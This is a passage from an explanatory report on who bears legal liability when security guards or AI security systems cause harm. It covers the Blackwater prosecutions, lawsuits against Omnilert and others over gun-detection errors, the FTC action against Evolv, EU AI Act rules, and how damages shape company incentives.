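4. Protect it from physical and cyber attacks.
5. Keep records of how it performs.
6. Tell people when AI affects them, and be able to explain its results.
7. Assess its effects on fundamental rights.
8. Investigate a system before buying it.
9. Involve workers and give them somewhere to raise concerns.
10. Ask the authorities when in doubt.

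For high-risk systems, the charter cites the EU AI Act's requirement to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Knightscope promises to keep recordings for only two weeks, though a log of alerts needn't include the video. If a company suspects that a system may harm people, it should tell the supplier and the authorities and stop using the system.

Most of this depends on the company's willingness. CoESS expected the legal duties for high-risk systems to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. The charter recommends complaint channels only where appropriate to the system and its use, and the company that would receive the complaints decides whether they are appropriate.

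## Who is legally responsible for harm

Voluntary codes don't compensate victims, so an injured person who wants compensation usually has to sue.

### When the guard is human

An employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes while doing the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It normally covers a guard who breaks someone's arm while throwing them out, but not one who attacks a personal enemy on a day off. An employer can also be liable for its own carelessness in hiring or supervision, such as failing to check a guard's licence.

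Clients are harder to sue because the guard works for someone else. They usually don't have to pay for a contractor's ordinary carelessness, but they may have to pay for their own bad decisions. After a guard killed Freddy Nelson in Portland, the jury assigned 80 per cent of the negligence to the client. But in *Irvine Company LLC v. Superior Court of Orange County* (2023), an injured woman argued that a property owner was liable because its security company had carelessly enforced the property's code. The California Court of Appeal held that the owner owed her no duty, since hiring guards hadn't increased the risk to her and she hadn't relied on them.

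Courts are also reluctant to make owners pay for crimes their security failed to prevent. On 4 December 2026 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that the owners of a shopping centre in Allen were not liable for a 2023 mass shooting that killed eight people. According to KERA News' *Texas Supreme Court dismisses lawsuit against Allen Premium Outlets owners* (2026), the court found that shootings at the owners' centres in other cities didn't make this one foreseeable enough.

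Two days earlier, a California appeal court had considered the 2019 shooting at the Gilroy Garlic Festival, where the gunman got in by cutting through a fence. KQED's *Gilroy Garlic Festival Shooting Victims Can Sue Security Company, Court Says* reports that the court ruled out claims against the city and the festival's hosts but let victims sue the security contractor, First Alarm, because it couldn't prove that patrolling the fence wasn't its job. A robot's stored patrol route could quickly settle such a dispute in either side's favour.

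Victims also have to prove that better security would have prevented the harm. *Stokes v. Forty Niners Stadium Management Co., LLC* (2024), a California Court of Appeal case, involved a man who was punched by another fan in a stadium car park after an American football game. The law firm Horvitz & Levy explains that the claim failed because the expert's view of what caused the fight was speculative.

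### The Blackwater prosecutions

Guards who work abroad can fall outside the reach of any court. In June 2004 the American-led authority governing Iraq gave contractors immunity from Iraqi law for acts under their contracts. That immunity still applied in September 2007, when Blackwater guards opened fire in Nisour Square, so any trial had to take place in the United States.

American law had a gap too, which the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Slatten* (2017) traces to Supreme Court rulings in 1957 and 1960. Those rulings stopped the military from court-martialling civilians who accompanied it abroad, and most ordinary American criminal laws don't apply overseas. In 2000 Congress passed the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act (MEJA), which covered the Defense Department's contractors. In 2004, after abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, Congress extended the Act to other agencies'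 contractors, but only if their work related to supporting a Defense Department mission.

Blackwater's guards worked for the State Department and argued that MEJA didn't cover them. The court disagreed because the military's mission included rebuilding Iraq, the diplomats were helping with that, and Blackwater's escorts had freed soldiers for other work. Guards protecting diplomats in a country with no American military mission might have escaped prosecution.

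The evidence caused even more trouble. The State Department had required the guards to give statements soon after the shootings, and prosecutors can't use a compelled statement against the person who made it. Some grand jury witnesses had relied on those statements, so a judge dismissed the case in 2009. An appeals court revived it in 2011, and new prosecutors took it to a new grand jury. By then it was too late to charge one guard, Nicholas Slatten, with manslaughter, so they charged him with first-degree murder.

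In 2014 a jury convicted Slatten of murder and three other guards of manslaughter and firearms offences. Slatten received a life sentence and the others 30 years and a day each. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the 30-year minimum was cruel and unusual punishment in this case. It also ordered a new trial for Slatten, because the jury should have heard another guard's statements that he himself had fired first.

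The next jury couldn't agree, but another convicted Slatten in December 2018. He received a second life sentence in August 2019, according to *Former Blackwater Employee Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Murder in 2007 Shooting*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia. The office counts 14 dead instead of the more commonly reported 17. The other three received new sentences of between 12½ and 15 years. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020, more than 13 years after the shootings. Nobody had prosecuted the company over the shootings, though it had settled several civil suits.

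Investigators who force guards to explain a shooting may learn quickly what happened but ruin a later prosecution. A machine's automatic log largely avoids this problem, because nobody has to give a statement to create it.

### American law and the Gaza guards

In *U.S. Bullets, U.S. Law*, Southey (2025) argues that American law now reaches private guards better than it did in 2007. Since 2023 the War Crimes Act has covered offenders of any nationality whom the authorities later find in the United States. But it mainly covers intentional killing and injury, so it might not apply to a guard whose untested rifle hit someone he had aimed to miss. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act (MEJA) would be harder to use than in Iraq, because the Gaza aid sites had no comparable link to a Defense Department mission.

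Officials also have some quicker options. The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation received a $30 million federal grant, and a grant recipient that knowingly lies about its performance can owe three times the government's losses. Export licences for guards' weapons usually allow only defensive use, so firing to control a crowd could violate the licence. Officials can also suspend a company from new federal contracts without a conviction if they have "adequate evidence" of a crime. Southey considers this kind of administrative action the most likely route to accountability.

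None of this proves that the guards broke the law, and the foundation denies that anyone fired on civilians at its sites. Six months after Southey's article, UG Solutions was seeking more work in Gaza. *Exclusive-US firm in Gaza aid program, criticized by UN, in talks* (Magid and Ayyub, 2026) reports that the company was talking to the Board of Peace, which President Trump set up to advance his plan for the territory. The company said its guards had secured only the aid sites and their immediate surroundings.

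Southey also recommended the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in American courts over some violations of international law, but victims have since lost much of that option. In 2024 three Iraqis used the statute to win $42 million from the contractor CACI over torture at Abu Ghraib. In June 2026 the Supreme Court sharply restricted such suits in *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, according to Common Dreams' *After Supreme Court Ruling, 4th Circuit Tosses Verdict Against US Company* (2026). An appeals court then reversed the award on 28 August (Lyskawa, *4th Circ. Reverses $42M Abu Ghraib Verdict Against CACI*, 2026). The men, who first sued in 2008, asked the Supreme Court on 30 November to restore it (Common Dreams' *'Correct This Injustice'*).

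### When the guard is a machine

A robot isn't an employee, so vicarious liability doesn't apply to its actions. If a guard carelessly knocks over a child, the guard's employer normally has to pay, but if a robot does it, the family has to show that someone was careless in choosing, maintaining or operating the robot, or that the product was defective. The provider is still liable for the mistakes of remote operators it employs, though this helps an injured person less as the provider moves more decisions from operators to software.

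Under American product liability law, a product can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. A robot that leaves the factory with a loose wheel has a manufacturing defect. To prove a design defect, an injured person often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of dangers it should have known about. American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product, so some claims about faulty software may have to rely on negligence instead.

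Suppose a shopping centre hires a provider to patrol its car park with a robot. One night, another company's software flags a photographer's folded tripod as a rifle. An operator watching eight robots looks at a single frame for four seconds and reports an armed man to the police. Officers force the photographer to the ground and break his wrist. His medical bills, lost work and pain total $200,000.

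The operator is an obvious person to sue but probably can't pay. The provider can, and it is liable if its operator was careless. The photographer would have to show that a careful operator would have recognised the tripod. That isn't certain, since ZeroEyes' reviewers also approved the picture of a student with a clarinet. He could also blame the provider for giving one operator eight robots. But if the log shows that this was the only alert in ten minutes, the workload probably didn't cause the mistake.

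The software maker could reply that all detectors make mistakes and that it told clients to have a person check every alert. The photographer would need an expert, and probably the maker's own test results, to show that a better design existed. The shopping centre is liable only if it did something wrong itself, such as ignoring monthly reports of false gun alerts. Each defendant could also blame the police, who could reply that they acted on a report of an armed man.

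In practice, the photographer would probably sue several of the companies and let them argue about their shares of the liability. He would have to act quickly because the provider may delete its recordings after two weeks. In August 2026 a California appeal court upheld a dentist's win in a suit over a woman's fatal fall outside the dentist's office, although someone had deleted the surveillance footage of the fall. Law360's *Calif. Panel Upholds Win For Dentist In Fatal Trip-And-Fall Suit* reports that the court ruled the deletion unintentional and therefore not spoliation, the wrongful destruction of evidence. The photographer should ask every company in writing to preserve its records, because a deletion after that would be much harder to excuse.

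### The Kenwood lawsuit

Four students sued on 17 November 2026 over the cancelled alert that brought armed police to Kenwood High School. The defendants include Omnilert, Baltimore County, its school board, the principal, the district's head of school safety and police officers. According to IBTimes UK, the students allege unreasonable searches, false arrest, false imprisonment and gross negligence. Their lawyer told WSVN that the case also raises product liability. No court has ruled on these allegations.

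Omnilert says its involvement ended once its system showed the alert as resolved, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*. That may be its best defence, because a company can escape liability if someone else's later, unforeseeable act caused the harm. The students can reply that the principal's mistake was foreseeable, citing the Maryland inspector general's finding that people viewing an alert on a phone could easily overlook its cancellation.

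A police sergeant had helped to cancel the alert, so the case against the police depends partly on what the responding officers knew. According to the complaint, an officer said after the search, "It's the Omnilert" (Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). This suggests that at least one officer knew about the system, but not that anyone there knew the alert had been cancelled.

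The complaint also quotes messages in which the principal and the school's police officer laughed. These may anger a jury, but they were sent after the search, so they are weak evidence of what the principal knew when she reported the alert.

The students want damages and a court order to stop the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. The order could protect other students more directly than money would. The district has already retrained its administrators, so the court would have to decide whether that was enough.

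### The Antioch lawsuit

Antonyous Henin, whom the gunman at Antioch High School shot in the arm, sued Omnilert on 1 May 2026 over a gun that its software missed. He also sued System Integrations, which installed the software. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* lists claims of product liability, negligent misrepresentation and violations of Tennessee's consumer law against Omnilert, and of negligent installation, testing and maintenance against System Integrations. These allegations are untested.

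Henin alleges that Omnilert promised to detect guns "before a shot is fired" although it knew, or should have known, that distance, lighting and camera angles could prevent this. According to the complaint, the company later removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added a warning about false alerts. NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company* quotes the complaint's argument that these changes confirm what Omnilert knew when it sold the system. The original promises are probably better evidence than the changes, because American courts often exclude later fixes as proof of fault so that companies are not discouraged from making them.

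Omnilert and the school district have explained the failure differently. Omnilert's chief executive said the gun wasn't visible, while a district spokesperson said the gunman "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read". If the gun was out of view of every camera, the people who chose and placed the cameras may be to blame. If a camera captured it from too far away, the case may depend on whether Omnilert told the district about the software's range.

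Henin says that the first shot hit him (NewsChannel 5's *Antioch High shooting survivor sues AI gun detection companies*). To win on the missed detection alone, he would have to show that the software should have detected the gun early enough for someone to act before that shot. He could also argue that the district would have bought traditional metal detectors, which the school lacked, if Omnilert had been more candid. For that argument, he would need evidence of what district officials believed when they signed the contract.

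The two lawsuits could affect how Omnilert sets its threshold. If courts made it pay only for missed guns, it would have a reason to flag almost anything, whereas paying only for false alerts would encourage it to flag less and miss more guns. Ideally, it would bear some of the cost of both mistakes.

### The action against Evolv

A regulator can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of making false or unsupported claims about how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. The FTC didn't have to prove that a missed weapon caused a particular injury, which is the hardest part of Henin's case.

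However, Evolv paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement. Only about two months later, within days of the Antioch shooting, Nashville's school district installed Evolv's scanners at the school.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act bans some security uses of AI and classifies others as high-risk:

| Use | Status |
|---|---|
| Building a face database from images gathered indiscriminately online or from security cameras | Banned |
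| Predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime | Banned |
| Reading emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons | Banned |
| Live face recognition in public places for law enforcement | Banned, with exceptions such as finding an abducted person or preventing an imminent attack |
| Searching for customers on a shop's face watchlist | High-risk |
| Classifying emergency calls | High-risk |
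| Checking that a face matches the badge someone presents | Not high-risk |

The Act bans live face recognition in public places only for law enforcement, though CoESS describes the ban as if it covered public places generally. The ban doesn't apply to a shop that searches for shoplifters for its own purposes, but data protection law may still forbid the search. In 2021 Spain's regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million over a system of this kind. Gun-detection software doesn't clearly fit any of the high-risk categories, unless perhaps it also helps decide how urgently to send the police.

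The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For face searches, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

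The bans have applied since February 2025, but these duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as face searches, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a robot or a remote server. Manufacturers are liable to injured people for harm caused by defects, even if they weren't careless, and can't remove that liability by contract. They can also be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply a necessary security update.

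The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to prove otherwise. A court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

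In Europe, these rules could help the photographer get the software maker's test results, but they wouldn't help him prove that the operator was careless, because national law governs that claim. The European Commission proposed making negligence claims about AI easier too, but withdrew the plan in 2025. The directive covers only certain kinds of harm, including physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. If a shop wrongly turns a customer away, the customer would usually need to rely on data protection or discrimination law instead.

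### Whether liability makes companies more careful

Nobody seems to have measured whether the threat of lawsuits makes security companies safer. In theory it should, if the companies expect to pay for the harm they cause. Roughly:

expected payment per injury = loss × chance of a claim × chance of winning × share the company keeps

Suppose half of the people with injuries like the photographer's make a claim and half of those win. Under the provider's contract, the client covers 60 per cent of any award and the provider pays the other 40 per cent. The provider then expects to pay $200,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = $20,000 per injury. If extra operators would cost $30,000 for each injury they prevented, the provider would save money by not hiring them, but society would lose $170,000 per injury.

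Better access to logs, which might raise the chance of winning to 80 per cent, and a ban on shifting costs to the client would change the calculation:

| Rules | Provider's expected payment |
|---|---|
| Poor access to logs, costs shifted | $20,000 |
| Good access to logs, costs shifted | $32,000 |
| Poor access to logs, no shifting | $50,000 |
| Good access to logs, no shifting | $80,000 |

Either change would make the extra operators worth hiring. Shifting costs to the client doesn't entirely remove the incentive for better supervision, because the client then has a reason to demand it. But a client that can't see how many robots each operator watches has little chance of getting it.

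Damages mainly influence employers rather than the people who make the mistakes. Joanna Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) found that officers in 44 large American police departments personally paid about 0.02 per cent of the money that plaintiffs received in civil-rights cases. Remote operators would rarely pay much either. This is fair when an employer gave them too many robots to watch, but it means lawsuits can improve supervision only if the employer responds to them.

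A large damages award can still influence how a company behaves. Baltimore County budgeted $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring, according to Matthews, so an award like the Nelson family's $20 million would equal about 36 years of that income. Insurance would reduce the company's loss, though an insurer might raise premiums or insist on better supervision. Maryland also limits many damages claims against local governments and school boards, which weakens the incentive for public clients.

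For police robots, the Policing Project proposes automatic logs of operators' commands, routine outside audits, and either a right for injured people to sue or an independent body that can compensate them. It also wants suppliers to be able to disable robots that a police force uses illegally. The audits would be particularly useful because many people never learn that a machine has wronged them. If guards follow a shopper around a store after a false face match, the shopper may notice the guards but not know that there is anyone to sue.
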